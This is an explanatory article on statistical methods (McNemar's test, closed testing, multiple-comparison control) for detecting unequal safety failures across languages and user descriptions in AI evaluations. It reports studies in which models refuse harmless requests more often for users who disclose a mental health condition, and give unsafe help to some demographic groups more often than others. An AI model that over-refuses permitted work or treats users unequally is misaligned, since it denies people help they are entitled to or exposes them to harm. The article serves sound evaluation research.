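# Closed testing for subgroup failures in AI safety evaluations: searching many groups of users and prompts without false alarms

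## Background: unequal safety failures and the false alarms that searching produces

In a safety evaluation of a language model, evaluators send test prompts to the model, a judge (a person or a second model) follows a rule to label each response as a failure or not, and the evaluators report the failure rate. One kind of failure is unsafe compliance, where the model gives harmful help it should have withheld, such as working instructions for making a poison. The other is over-refusal, where the model refuses a harmless request, such as a question about which household cleaners give off dangerous fumes when mixed.

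In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found almost no correlation (r = −0.03) between how often a model refuses harmless prompts and how often it complies unsafely with harmful ones. They tested 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% of harmless prompts but complied unsafely with 29.71% of harmful ones. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts and still complied unsafely with 11.70% of the harmful ones.

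Those models are small. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers a stronger one. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product places before the user's message), the model had a harmless response rate of 94.67% on clearly harmful single requests and refused no benign ones. Both figures are averages over 16 policy areas and seven languages. The 5.3% failure rate could mean that the model failed equally often in every language. If each language had the same number of prompts, it could also mean that the model failed 20% of the time in one language and 2.9% in the other six. The average does not distinguish these cases, though the difference matters to people who speak the language with the 20% failure rate.

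Evaluators divide the results into subgroups, also called slices. A subgroup is a set of test cases that share stated attributes, such as medical questions in Hindi. An attribute is any recorded property of the prompt or the accompanying user description. Refusal rates can differ by topic. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of questions about abortion and 2.5% of questions about Ukraine. They can also differ by user description. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of harmless tasks when it knew nothing about the user, 38.1% when the prompt included a short biography, and 46.0% when the biography also disclosed a mental health condition.

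A disparity is a difference in failure rate between two user descriptions, or between a subgroup and a stated reference. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) comes close to isolating one because it kept the prompts identical while changing the user's stated identity. For 706 prompts, the model answered under some identities and refused under others. Within those prompts, refusal rates for users described as Black and as White differed by far more than chance would explain (z = 11.3). This difference is better evidence of a disparity than the mixed outcomes alone, since a model that samples its words at random can refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next.

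### Unequal protection across languages

Some of the largest known disparities are between languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open moderation systems on public test suites of hateful and harmless messages in eleven languages. Moderation systems flag messages instead of answering them, but missing a harmful message corresponds to unsafe compliance, and flagging a harmless one corresponds to over-refusal. The five systems were a keyword list, a toxicity classifier and three guard models (language models trained to screen text for harm). The table gives the share of implicit hate (hateful statements without slurs, profanity or explicit insults) that each system missed in three of the languages. The Hindi is in Latin script, as much informal Hindi online is.

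| System | English | Arabic | Romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 60.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Toxicity classifier | 42.1% | 51.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 15.0% | 49.7% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 8.6% | 63.4% | 77.1% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 0.7% | 15.9% | 40.0% |

The larger Qwen3Guard does better than the smaller one in English but worse in Arabic and romanised Hindi. The messages are readable enough for native speakers, who labelled the same cases with a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases) of 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in romanised Hindi. The classifier missed few hateful messages in Hindi, but it also flagged 57.7% of the harmless ones.

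Part of each difference between languages may come from how the cases were written, because the test suites match by type of message and are not translations of one another. The guard models' makers built them to judge requests to an assistant, which is a related but different task from detecting hate speech. All three authors are connected to Tuteliq, a company that develops the kind of behaviour-based detection the paper argues for, although they tested none of its products. None of this seems enough to explain a rise from 8.6% to 77.1%.

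The same experiment also produced a disparity that may be due to chance. The larger Qwen3Guard flagged 31.1% of harmless messages in Polish and 19.9% in romanised Hindi, a gap of 11.2 points. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that a gap of about 11.6 points would appear on average even if the system treated all eleven languages identically, so a ranking of languages could suggest a bias against Polish speakers that may not exist. For missed hate, the observed gap was 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected from chance.

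### Why equal service still leaves a worst language

Suppose that ten languages each have a true failure rate of 10% and that the evaluators test 100 cases in each. The observed rates will scatter around 10% with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{100}} = 0.03,$$

or 3 percentage points. A scatter that size is unremarkable for any one language. But the evaluator who reports the gap between the best and the worst has picked out the two most extreme of ten noisy numbers, and for ten independent draws from a bell curve these lie about 3.08 standard deviations apart on average. That comes to 9.2 points. In simulations with 20,000 repetitions per setting, Sabadin and colleagues obtained exactly this figure.

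With 400 cases per language instead of 100, the standard deviation halves, and so does the expected gap, to 4.6 points. The expected gap grows with the number of languages. With 100 cases each, it is 3.4 points for two equally served languages and 11.1 for twenty. This makes it hard to compare gaps across attributes with different numbers of values. In *Framing the Narrative*, the refusal rates of Llama 3.1 8B varied by 17 points across the user's race and by 13 across the user's ideology. Race had ten categories, and the expected gap is wider with ten categories than with two or three even when the attribute has no effect.

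The usual way to put a confidence interval around the gap, the bootstrap, does not solve this problem. A computer draws a new sample of cases, with replacement, from each language's results, recalculates the gap, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the recalculated gaps form the interval. In simulations by Sabadin and colleagues, this interval never covered a true gap of zero. The gap is a maximum minus a minimum, so it cannot be negative, and it equals zero only when all ten resampled rates are identical, which almost never happens. The lower end of the interval is therefore above zero even when the system treats everyone equally, and a reader who takes "the interval excludes zero" as proof of a disparity will find one in every evaluation. The interval is also unreliable when a disparity exists, since it covered a true gap of 10 points in only 64–76% of repetitions instead of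 the intended 95%.

A permutation test avoids the problem by first assuming that all languages are served equally well. The computer shuffles the recorded outcomes across languages, keeping each language's number of cases fixed, and recalculates the gap after each shuffle. The evaluator can then compare the observed gap with the gaps that arise when language makes no difference.

### One test, and then two hundred

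The null hypothesis is the assumption under test. In a subgroup audit, the null hypothesis for each subgroup is that it has no disparity. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. In the permutation test, it is approximately the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the observed gap. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. By convention, an evaluator rejects the null hypothesis, and so claims a disparity, when the p-value is 0.05 or less. With a valid test, this rule produces a false claim at most 5% of the time when no disparity exists.

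The permutation test on the gap covers all the languages at once. Rejecting its null hypothesis supports the claim that the languages differ somewhere, but it does not support the claim that Arabic in particular is badly served. For that the evaluator needs a test for each subgroup, and the 5% limit applies to each test separately. If m tests are independent, every null hypothesis is true, and each test has exactly a 5% chance of a false rejection, the probability of at least one false rejection is

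$$1 - 0.95^m.$$

The probability of at least one false alarm is 40% for 10 tests, 92% for 50, and 99.996% for 200, so an evaluator with 200 independent subgroups and no real disparities would avoid a false alarm in only about one of every 28,500 evaluations. The average number of false alarms rises in proportion to the number of tests, from 0.5 to 2.5 to 10. Tests that share data are not independent, and overlap usually lowers the probability of a false alarm somewhat. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), the probability for six comparisons among four models was about 19% in simulation, compared with 26% under independence. Overlap does not change the average number of false alarms, which stays at 5% of the true null hypotheses, but it makes them more likely to occur together in the same evaluation.

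The familywise error rate is the probability of rejecting at least one true null hypothesis in a whole set of tests, called the family. Weak control limits this rate when every null hypothesis is true, while strong control limits it no matter which null hypotheses are true.

The difference matters as soon as one subgroup has a real disparity. Suppose an evaluator with 50 subgroups first tests, at the 5% level, whether there is any disparity at all, and tests the 50 individually at the same level only if the overall test rejects. When no disparity exists, the evaluator stops after the overall test 95% of the time, so the procedure has weak control. Now suppose the system serves one subgroup, say romanised Hindi, much worse, while the other 49 show no disparity. The overall test correctly rejects nearly every time. The evaluator then tests 49 true null hypotheses without correcting for multiple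 testing, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false claim is again about 92%. Given the guard-model results, anyone auditing a safety system should expect to be in this second situation, where weak control gives almost no protection against false claims.

Another standard is the false discovery rate, the expected share of claims that are false. An evaluator who holds it at 5% and publishes 40 disparities should be prepared for about two of them to be false. If no disparities exist, every claim is false, and the false discovery rate equals the familywise error rate, the chance of making at least one false claim. Otherwise, limiting the false discovery rate is less strict, and the choice between the two depends on how readers will use each claim.

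### Counting the subgroups

Two hundred tests is a modest number for a safety evaluation. The suite that Anthropic used covers 16 policy areas and seven languages, which already gives 112 combinations, or cells. If evaluators added four user descriptions and three prompt forms (perhaps a direct question, a role-play and a coding task), there would be 16 × 7 × 4 × 3 = 1,344 cells. A disparity could also span many cells, affecting all Hindi prompts, for example, or all role-plays about weapons in any language. If each attribute can be either fixed at one value or left open, there are 17 × 8 × 5 × 4 − 1 = 2,719 subgroups, excluding the whole suite. Testing each at the 5% level would give about 136 false alarms on average if no disparity existed. This count excludes subgroups that merge values, such as "Arabic or Hindi", and seven languages alone can form 126 groupings that contain some of them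 but not all.

Ten thousand prompts spread over 1,344 cells also leave only seven or eight in each on average, too few to detect anything but an enormous difference. Researchers in medicine and social science faced this problem long before anyone audited chatbots. In *Strong control of the family-wise error rate in observational studies*, Hsu, Zubizarreta and colleagues studied how Chile's 2010 earthquake changed people's income from work, and whether it affected some kinds of people more. Combining six attributes, including sex, health and household size, gave 360 types of person, but the study had only 2,106 matched pairs, on average fewer than six per type.

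A computer can search for the few subgroups that look worst so that only those are tested, but this is no improvement if the tests don't account for the comparisons made during the search. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) gives an example from question answering, where the failures are wrong answers and the arithmetic is the same. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 59 of 115 questions wrong, an error rate of 51%. SliceLine, a program that searches combinations of attributes for high error rates, found groups with error rates of 85–93%. But when the researchers tested 41 properties of the questions with an allowance for chance patterns, none passed.

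In a separate run with 34 properties, only one passed an ordinary test. Questions with that property had an error rate 36 points lower than the remaining questions, but the difference shrank to 5 points on examples held back from the search. The original p-value was 0.008, which would be persuasive for a single planned test. But 34 tests of true null hypotheses would produce 0.28 p-values that small on average, so an apparent finding this strong is not very surprising.

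The model's errors may still have had a pattern. In simulated audits of the same size, the procedure of Repantis and colleagues confirmed a real 15-point difference less than 4% of the time. A stricter threshold alone reduces false alarms but misses more real disparities. Dividing the 5% limit equally among 2,719 subgroups, for example, would require a p-value below 0.00002 for each, which is rarely achievable in small subgroups.

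Evaluators therefore need to search widely, test few subgroups, and still account for the search. First, they collect comparable outcomes, so that a difference in failures reflects the user or the language and not a different mix of requests. Second, they use those outcomes to find a small number of candidate subgroups. Third, they test the candidates under strong control of the familywise error rate, even though the same data may have suggested them. Hsu and colleagues devised the method for the last two steps. It uses a decision tree to choose the subgroups, then closed testing, which rejects a null hypothesis only when it can also reject every combination of null hypotheses that includes it. They designed the method for matched pairs of people, and the case for using it on pairs of prompts is based on reasoning from that setting.

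## Designing the comparison: outcomes, prompt pairs and sample size

Closed testing can limit false claims only if the p-values it takes as input are valid. Their validity depends on choices that evaluators should make before they see any results, because choosing afterwards is like running extra tests. For example, an evaluator who can still choose between two kinds of failure, two directions and three ways of combining repeated responses is in effect running twelve tests.

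### Choices to make in advance

Unsafe compliance and over-refusal need separate tests. If a user description makes a model more cautious, over-refusal rises while unsafe compliance falls, and a combined failure rate could hide both changes. Reporting only one kind of failure is also misleading. Sabadin and colleagues tested moderation systems and found that the language in which a system performs worst can look the most fairly treated when a report covers only false positives (harmless messages that the system flagged).

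Evaluators also need a rule for responses that do not fit the measure. Bias evaluations that score the content of answers often discard refusals, because a two-word refusal has almost no content to score. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), the disparity was in which users the model refused, so discarding refusals removed it before scoring. In a study of over-refusal, a refusal must count as a failure, and the plan should state how to treat empty or truncated responses.

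The evaluator next chooses between a one-sided and a two-sided test. A one-sided test checks whether one version of the prompt, chosen beforehand, produces more failures, while a two-sided test checks for a difference in either direction. The one-sided test needs less data but cannot detect the opposite disparity. Choosing the side after seeing which version failed more often raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 10%.

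The plan should also name the smallest disparity that matters, since a large enough test suite makes trivial gaps statistically significant. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which compares prompts for classifying documents, could detect differences of about 0.35 percentage points with 38,377 documents, but only 1.2 to 2.4 points with 1,001. Few people would change a safety filter over a 0.35-point gap, but a smaller minimum makes sense for help with mass-casualty weapons than for refusals of cooking questions.

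A search can form subgroups only from the permitted attributes. Each attribute, such as language, topic or prompt form, should describe the prompt and be recorded before the model responds. Response length does not qualify because long answers to harmful requests are often the unsafe ones, so a subgroup of long answers would have a high failure rate almost by definition.

The last choice is the number of responses per prompt. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B answered a questionnaire in the role of 627 personas, three times each. The model refused for 8.3% to 10.2% of the personas in a single run, for 17.1% in at least one of the three runs, and for 2.7% in all three. The rule for combining runs could therefore change the reported refusal rate about sixfold.

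Repeated responses reduce only part of the noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which arises because a model answers the same question differently each time, from data noise, which arises because the evaluator happened to draw these questions and not others. With N prompts and K responses to each, the variance of the average result is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\text{data variance} + \frac{\text{prediction variance}}{K}\right).$$

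For a fixed total of N × K responses, this is smallest when K = 1, so adding new prompts helps more than repeating old ones. Repeats help when prompts are scarce, as they often are in a small subgroup. Wang estimates that on a programming benchmark with 164 questions, two models must typically differ by about 11 points for a significant result if the analysis ignores that they answered the same questions. Pairing the answers reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. These figures are for correctness, and the gain could be different for refusals or harmful answers.

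### Prompt pairs, and comparisons between different prompts

In the paired design, the evaluator sends each request in two versions, called a prompt pair, that differ only in the feature under study. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* used this design on 176 tasks from a benchmark for AI agents, in harmful and harmless forms. One version began with a short biography of a project coordinator who reads, watches movies and occasionally travels. The other added one sentence, "I have a mental health condition." The task, the tools and the scoring stayed the same.

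The two versions in each pair share a language, a topic and a form, and these attributes define the subgroups. The evaluator can ask whether the disclosure matters more for medical tasks, for example. The user description cannot define a subgroup because every pair contains both descriptions.

Evaluators also have to choose how a prompt conveys the user's identity. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Gemma 3 12B refused far less often when dialect signalled the user's identity than when a profile stated it. An edit can also change more than the evaluator intends. *AgentFairBench* (2026) varies only names and attributes any disparity to everything a name suggests, not to race alone.

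Some comparisons do not allow pairs, because a question about abortion, for example, cannot be turned into the same question about Ukraine. For topics and many prompt forms, the evaluator has to compare a subgroup with the remaining cases, and the null hypothesis becomes that the average probability of failure is the same in both. In this unpaired design, a higher failure rate in the subgroup may only mean that its prompts are harder.

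Al Hasan and Biswas describe one form of this problem. In the benchmarks they used, some demographic groups appear more often in toxic prompts and others in benign ones, so raw refusal rates by group can mislead. Suppose a model refuses 90% of toxic prompts and 5% of benign ones, whichever group they mention. If 80% of the prompts about one group are toxic, the model refuses 73% of them. If 20% of the prompts about another group are toxic, it refuses 22%, and the 51-point gap comes entirely from the mix of prompts.

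Separating harmful from harmless prompts removes this error, but harmful prompts also vary in how hard they are to recognise. Sabadin and colleagues compared each system's ability to rank harmful messages above harmless ones with the accuracy of an individual native speaker on the same cases. The system fell short in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. This comparison adjusts for cases that are hard for people, but a case can be easy for a native speaker and hard for a model for reasons unrelated to its language.

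An evaluator can avoid needing a comparison group by testing whether a subgroup's failure rate exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 5%. A rejection does not show unequal treatment, since the subgroup's prompts may simply be difficult, but it may be enough for a release decision. A model that gives dangerous help on 12% of harmful requests in some language is equally dangerous whether or not difficult prompts explain the rate.

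### The null hypothesis for prompt pairs

Let $A_i$ and $B_i$ be the outcomes of the two versions of prompt $i$. For a subgroup $S$, the paired null hypothesis is

$$H_S:\ A_i \text{ and } B_i \text{ have the same distribution, for every prompt } i \text{ in } S.$$

The hypothesis allows some prompts to be much harder than others. It requires only that the choice of version makes no difference for any prompt.

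When the outcome is pass or fail, the probability of failure determines the whole distribution, so $H_S$ holds exactly when $p_i^A = p_i^B$ for every prompt in the subgroup. With graded harm scores, equal averages are a weaker condition than $H_S$. Suppose a judge scores harm from 0 to 1, version A always scores 0.5, and version B scores 0 half of the time and 1 the other half. The averages are equal, but $H_S$ is false because only version B ever produces a complete set of harmful instructions.

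*Differential Harm Propensity* used a sign-flip test on its harm scores. The test randomly keeps or reverses the sign of each task's score difference, repeats this many times, and compares the real average difference with the resulting averages. If $H_S$ is true and the two responses are independent, a difference of any given size is as likely to be positive as negative, so the reversals show how the average would vary by chance. Equal averages do not guarantee this symmetry, so the exact 5% limit applies to the hypothesis of equal distributions. The same test suits an evaluator who collects several responses per version and records the share that fail.

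$H_S$ is also stronger than the hypothesis that the subgroup's overall failure rates are equal. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calls $H_S$ the sharp hypothesis and the weaker one marginal. If a disclosure raised refusals on half of the prompts and lowered them equally on the other half, the overall rates would match but $H_S$ would be false. A test on the subgroup's totals would rarely detect this, which is one reason to search for smaller subgroups.

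### McNemar's test on the discordant pairs

A pair is discordant when exactly one version fails. If the model produces the two responses independently, the probabilities of the two kinds of discordant pair are

$$P(\text{only A fails}) = p_i^A(1-p_i^B), \qquad P(\text{only B fails}) = p_i^B(1-p_i^A).$$

The probability that only version A fails minus the probability that only version B fails is $p_i^A - p_i^B$, so the two probabilities are equal exactly when the null hypothesis holds for that prompt. Under the null hypothesis, the failure in a discordant pair therefore has probability 1/2 of being version A's. This is true whether the versions fail on the prompt 1% or 60% of the time, so the probability doesn't depend on the prompt's difficulty.

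With n discordant pairs from unrelated prompts, the number in which A failed follows the same distribution as the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin. (Prompts that share a template or a source are not unrelated, and they need a different analysis.) If A failed in x of the pairs, the one-sided p-value is

$$P(X \ge x) = \sum_{k=x}^{n} \binom{n}{k} \frac{1}{2^n}.$$

This is the exact form of McNemar's test, whose original version dates from 1947. For a two-sided test, the evaluator doubles the smaller tail probability. The one-sided p-value is also valid for the broader null hypothesis that version A is no worse than B on any prompt, because the probability of 1/2 then becomes an upper limit. Rejecting that hypothesis therefore supports the claim that A is worse than B on at least one prompt.

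The results for Claude Opus 4.5 on harmless tasks show the calculation. The refusal rates given earlier correspond to 67 of the 176 tasks with the plain biography and 81 with the disclosure, and the exact two-sided p-value was 0.013. Only one set of counts fits all of these figures:

| | Refused with disclosure | Did not refuse with disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| **Refused with plain biography** | 60 | 7 |
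| **Did not refuse with plain biography** | 21 | 88 |

The test excludes the 148 pairs in which the model behaved the same way both times. Of the 28 discordant pairs, 21 went against the user who disclosed a condition. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven, in either direction, 1.3% of the time (a p-value of 0.013). A test that treated the 352 runs as unrelated would give a p-value of about 0.13. The paired result is still not conclusive because the study tested eight models, and a correction that limits the false discovery rate raised the p-value for Opus 4.5 to 0.100.

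Some software uses a chi-squared approximation to the binomial formula. The two methods usually give similar p-values, but the difference can decide a borderline case. For one pair of models in Kotawala's study, the approximation gave p = 0.049 and the exact test gave p = 0.054.

### A study that discarded its pairing

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, varied the user description on a much larger scale and measured unsafe compliance. They turned Chinese and American court judgments into 5,747 requests for help with crimes or with excuses for them, then inserted a phrase such as "As a woman" or "As a young adult" between the description of the situation and the request. GPT-4o judged the responses and agreed with human raters more than 96% of the time.

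In the American cases, GPT-4o gave unsafe help to non-white users about 4.6 percentage points more often than to white users, and o3-mini did so about 3.7 points more often. In the Chinese cases, GPT-4o gave unsafe help to elderly users about 5.7 points more often than to young adults. An evaluator who expected disadvantaged users to be refused more often, and so planned only a one-sided test for that, would have missed all three disparities.

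The prompts were matched, but the analysis used chi-squared tests for independent groups. The stated sample size for comparing men and women in the Chinese cases is 5,684, which counts each of 2,842 instructions twice. DeepSeek-R1 gave unsafe help to women about 2.4 percentage points more often than to men (p = 0.070), which Wang and colleagues reported as not significant.

Pairing multiplies the variance of such a gap by roughly 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the two outcomes for the same instruction. A correlation of only 0.15 would have brought the p-value below 0.05. Kotawala measured correlations between 0.45 and 0.99 for neighbouring models on one benchmark, and two responses from a single model to nearly identical prompts are probably correlated at least as strongly. The evidence for a gender disparity in DeepSeek-R1 is therefore probably stronger than the published p-value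 indicates, but confirming this would require the paired counts.

### How many prompt pairs a subgroup needs

A subgroup with four discordant pairs cannot produce a significant result at the 0.05 level, because even if all four go the same way, the one-sided p-value is 1/16 = 0.0625. Five pairs can reach 1/32 = 0.031, and a one-sided test at 0.01 needs at least seven. A two-sided test at 0.05 needs at least six. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) skipped McNemar's test when a comparison had fewer than five discordant pairs, but its tests were two-sided, so comparisons with exactly five could not reach 0.05 either.

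These minimums only make a rejection possible. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when a disparity of a stated size exists, and a common target is 80%. If version A accounts for a share θ of the discordant pairs, the number of discordant pairs needed is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}z_\alpha + z_\beta\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}}{\theta - \tfrac{1}{2}}\right)^2.$$

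Here $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a one-sided limit of 0.05 and 2.326 for 0.01, and $z_\beta$ is 0.842 for 80% power. For a 2:1 split, θ is 2/3, and the formula gives 53.5 at the 0.05 limit, which rounds up to 54. A two-sided test at 0.05 would need 69. The 0.01 limit matters because an evaluator who tests several subgroups will need smaller p-values for some of them. For example, dividing 5% equally among five candidate subgroups leaves 1% for each.

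To convert discordant pairs into prompt pairs, the evaluator divides by the share of pairs expected to be discordant. The table assumes 6%.

| Split of discordant pairs | Gap in failure rates | Discordant pairs at 0.05 | Prompt pairs at 0.05 | Discordant pairs at 0.01 | Prompt pairs at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3:2 | 1.2 points | 153 | 2,550 | 249 | 4,150 |
| 2:1 | 2 points | 54 | 900 | 88 | 1,467 |
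| 3:1 | 3 points | 23 | 384 | 38 | 634 |

The true requirements are slightly higher. The formula uses a bell curve, while the exact test can only reject at whole numbers of pairs. With 54 discordant pairs and a 2:1 split, the exact test has about 77% power, and 58 pairs raise this to about 81%. Kotawala found a similar shortfall in simulations, where the exact test had a median power of 76% at sample sizes meant to give 80%. The number of discordant pairs also varies by chance. A formula that allows for this gives about 920 prompt pairs instead of 900, and about 1,500 instead of 1,467.

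Evaluators seldom know the discordance rate in advance, so they can benefit from a small pilot run on prompts outside the main suite. Randomness in the model's responses produces discordant pairs even without a disparity. If a model failed independently 3.1% of the time on every prompt in both versions, about 6% of the pairs would be discordant. The rate was 16% for Opus 4.5 and the mental health disclosure, so 54 discordant pairs would require only about 340 prompt pairs.

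In these calculations, tests on small subgroups have little power. With 150 prompt pairs and 6% discordance, the evaluator can expect nine discordant pairs, and at least eight of them must go against the same version for a one-sided p-value below 0.05. If the true split is 2:1, this happens 14% of the time. A suite of 10,000 prompt pairs could be divided into about eleven non-overlapping subgroups of 900 pairs each, far fewer than the 1,344 cells in the earlier example.

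Unpaired comparisons usually need even more prompts. Across 40 comparisons of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the median number of questions required by the unpaired formula was 2.15 times that for the paired formula. Adapting a calculator built for unpaired data can also produce too small a sample. To compare accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation (r) of 0.3, an evaluator needs 1,028 paired questions. With three widely used tools, a user who multiplies the sample size for one group by 1 − r would get 515.

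### A moderation audit with twelve cases in its smallest group

Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, audited a classifier that screens TikTok videos for material unsuitable for children. They rebuilt the published system, ran it on 790 test clips, and compared error rates by language. Each language had different videos, so the design was unpaired. Before testing, they decided to count a disparity as real only if the gap was at least 5 percentage points and was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

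The classifier wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 harmless clips whose language the software could not identify (16.67%) and 4 of the 46 harmless English clips (8.70%). The gap of 7.97 points met the first condition but was far from meeting the second (p = 0.59). The test set held 74 clips in the unidentified group and 234 in English, but only harmless clips can produce a false positive. With so few of them, one more error in the unidentified group would have roughly doubled the gap.

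In a simulation, Subasi and Chudziak estimated the power of this comparison at about 11%. For 80% power, the classifier would have had to flag 45–50% of the harmless clips in the smaller group, a gap of 36 to 41 percentage points. The non-significant result is therefore almost no evidence that the classifier treats the groups equally. Subasi and Chudziak could not add clips to a published test set, but evaluators who build their own suite can run the same simulation first and then either collect more harmless cases for a small group or leave it out of the planned tests.

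## Closed testing step by step

The tests described so far give a valid p-value for one subgroup at a time. An evaluator with several subgroups also needs a rule for turning the p-values into claims. Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel published such a rule, closed testing, in 1976. It works for any number G of subgroups fixed in advance and strongly controls the familywise error rate. Subgroups found by searching the same data need a further safeguard.

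### The procedure

Let $H_1, \dots, H_G$ be the null hypotheses of the G subgroups. For any set J of subgroups, the intersection hypothesis

$$H_J = \bigcap_{j \in J} H_j$$

states that no subgroup in J has a disparity. Rejecting it supports the claim that at least one of them has a disparity, without identifying which. A set may contain a single subgroup, so the original null hypotheses are on the list too. Since each subgroup can be in J or out of it, and the empty set does not count, there are $2^G - 1$ intersection hypotheses. That is 7 for three subgroups and 1,023 for ten.

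The evaluator then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a local test for each intersection hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the test must have at most a probability α of rejecting it.
2. Run every local test at the full level α, without any correction for their number.
3. Reject $H_i$ only if the local tests reject every intersection hypothesis that includes subgroup i.

With three subgroups, claiming that subgroup 1 has a disparity requires rejecting $H_1$, $H_{\{1,2\}}$, $H_{\{1,3\}}$ and $H_{\{1,2,3\}}$. Rejecting all four rules out every way in which subgroup 1 could have no disparity: alone, together with subgroup 2, together with subgroup 3, or together with both.

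The largest p-value among these local tests is the adjusted p-value for the subgroup. The evaluator can compare it directly with α.

### Why a false claim is unlikely

It may seem odd that the procedure runs up to thousands of tests at the 5% level and still makes a false claim at most 5% of the time. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, gives a short proof. Let T be the set of all subgroups that have no disparity. The evaluator does not know T. If it is empty, no claim can be false. Otherwise $H_T$ is true, and a false claim means rejecting $H_i$ for some subgroup i in T. But $H_T$ is one of the intersection hypotheses that include subgroup i, so the evaluator cannot make the false claim without also rejecting $H_T$. Therefore

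$$P(\text{at least one false claim}) \le P(\text{local test rejects } H_T) \le \alpha.$$

The argument holds for every possible T, as strong control requires. For a given T, it needs only the local test for $H_T$ to be valid, but since T could be any set, the evaluator needs all the local tests to be valid.

The proof also explains what went wrong in the earlier example of 50 subgroups with one real disparity. There, T contained the 49 unaffected subgroups, and the evaluator could make a false claim about one of them without first rejecting the intersection of their null hypotheses, a step that closed testing requires.

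### Four local tests

Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel left the choice of local test open. The usual tests combine the p-values of the subgroups in J. Let k be the number of subgroups in J and $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(k)}$ their sorted p-values.

**Bonferroni's test** multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of subgroups:

$$p_J = k\,p_{(1)}.$$

If a null hypothesis is true, the probability that its p-value is at most α/k is no more than α/k. If all k null hypotheses are true, the probability that at least one of their p-values is that small is therefore no more than α, however the p-values depend on each other. Closed testing with Bonferroni's test gives the same claims as Holm's method, which compares the smallest of all G p-values with α/G, the next smallest with α/(G − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

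Evaluators can also divide α unequally. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (2025) calls this weighted form the most common local test. Each subgroup in J has a weight, the weights add up to at most 1, and the test rejects if any subgroup's p-value is at or below its weight times α. An evaluator could give more weight to weapons requests than to cooking questions, as long as the weights do not depend on the results.

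**Simes' test** uses all the p-values:

$$p_J = \min_{i=1,\dots,k} \frac{k\,p_{(i)}}{i}.$$

The first term is Bonferroni's p-value, so Simes' p-value is never larger. Closed testing with Simes' test is Hommel's method, which rejects everything Holm's method rejects and sometimes more. Simes' test is valid for independent p-values and for many dependent ones. Hemerik considers it hard to find a form of dependence that makes it invalid, but unlike Bonferroni's test, it isn't guaranteed to be valid under every form of dependence.

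**Fisher's test** multiplies the p-values together, which is the same as adding their logarithms:

$$X = -2\sum_{j \in J} \ln p_j.$$

If the null hypotheses are true and the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. Large values of X are evidence against $H_J$.

**The truncated product**, which Zaykin and colleagues introduced in 2002, multiplies only the p-values at or below a cutoff τ, such as 0.10. Call this product W. For independent uniform p-values and any w below 1,

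$$P(W \le w) = \sum_{r=1}^{k} \binom{k}{r}(1-\tau)^{k-r}\,Q_r(w),$$

where r counts the p-values at or below τ, and

$$Q_r(w) = \begin{cases} \tau^r & \text{if } w \ge \tau^r, \\ w\displaystyle\sum_{s=0}^{r-1}\frac{(r\ln\tau - \ln w)^s}{s!} & \text{if } w < \tau^r. \end{cases}$$

If no p-value reaches the cutoff, the combined p-value is 1. With τ = 1 the test is Fisher's.

In the forms given here, Fisher's test and the truncated product both need independent p-values. McNemar's tests on different subgroups give independent p-values if the subgroups share no prompts and the prompts are unrelated. When subgroups overlap, as all Hindi prompts and all medical prompts do, their p-values are dependent because the medical prompts in Hindi affect both.

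As an extreme example, suppose an evaluator enters the same subgroup twice by mistake, so the two p-values are identical, and tests the intersection of the two hypotheses at the 5% level. If there is no disparity, Bonferroni's test falsely rejects 2.5% of the time and Simes' test 5%. Fisher's test falsely rejects 9.3% of the time, and the truncated product with τ = 0.10 does so 10% of the time, because both count the same evidence twice.

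When the p-values are independent, the best test depends on how many subgroups have a disparity. The table gives the combined p-value for two patterns.

| Four p-values | Bonferroni | Simes | Fisher | Truncated product (τ = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.276 | 0.081 |
| 0.06, 0.06, 0.06, 0.06 | 0.240 | 0.060 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

Bonferroni's test is good at detecting one strong disparity among unaffected subgroups, and Fisher's is good at detecting several moderate ones. In the first row, the three weak results mask the strong one in Fisher's test. The truncated product is less affected by the p-values of 0.90 because it leaves them out.

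### An example with four subgroups

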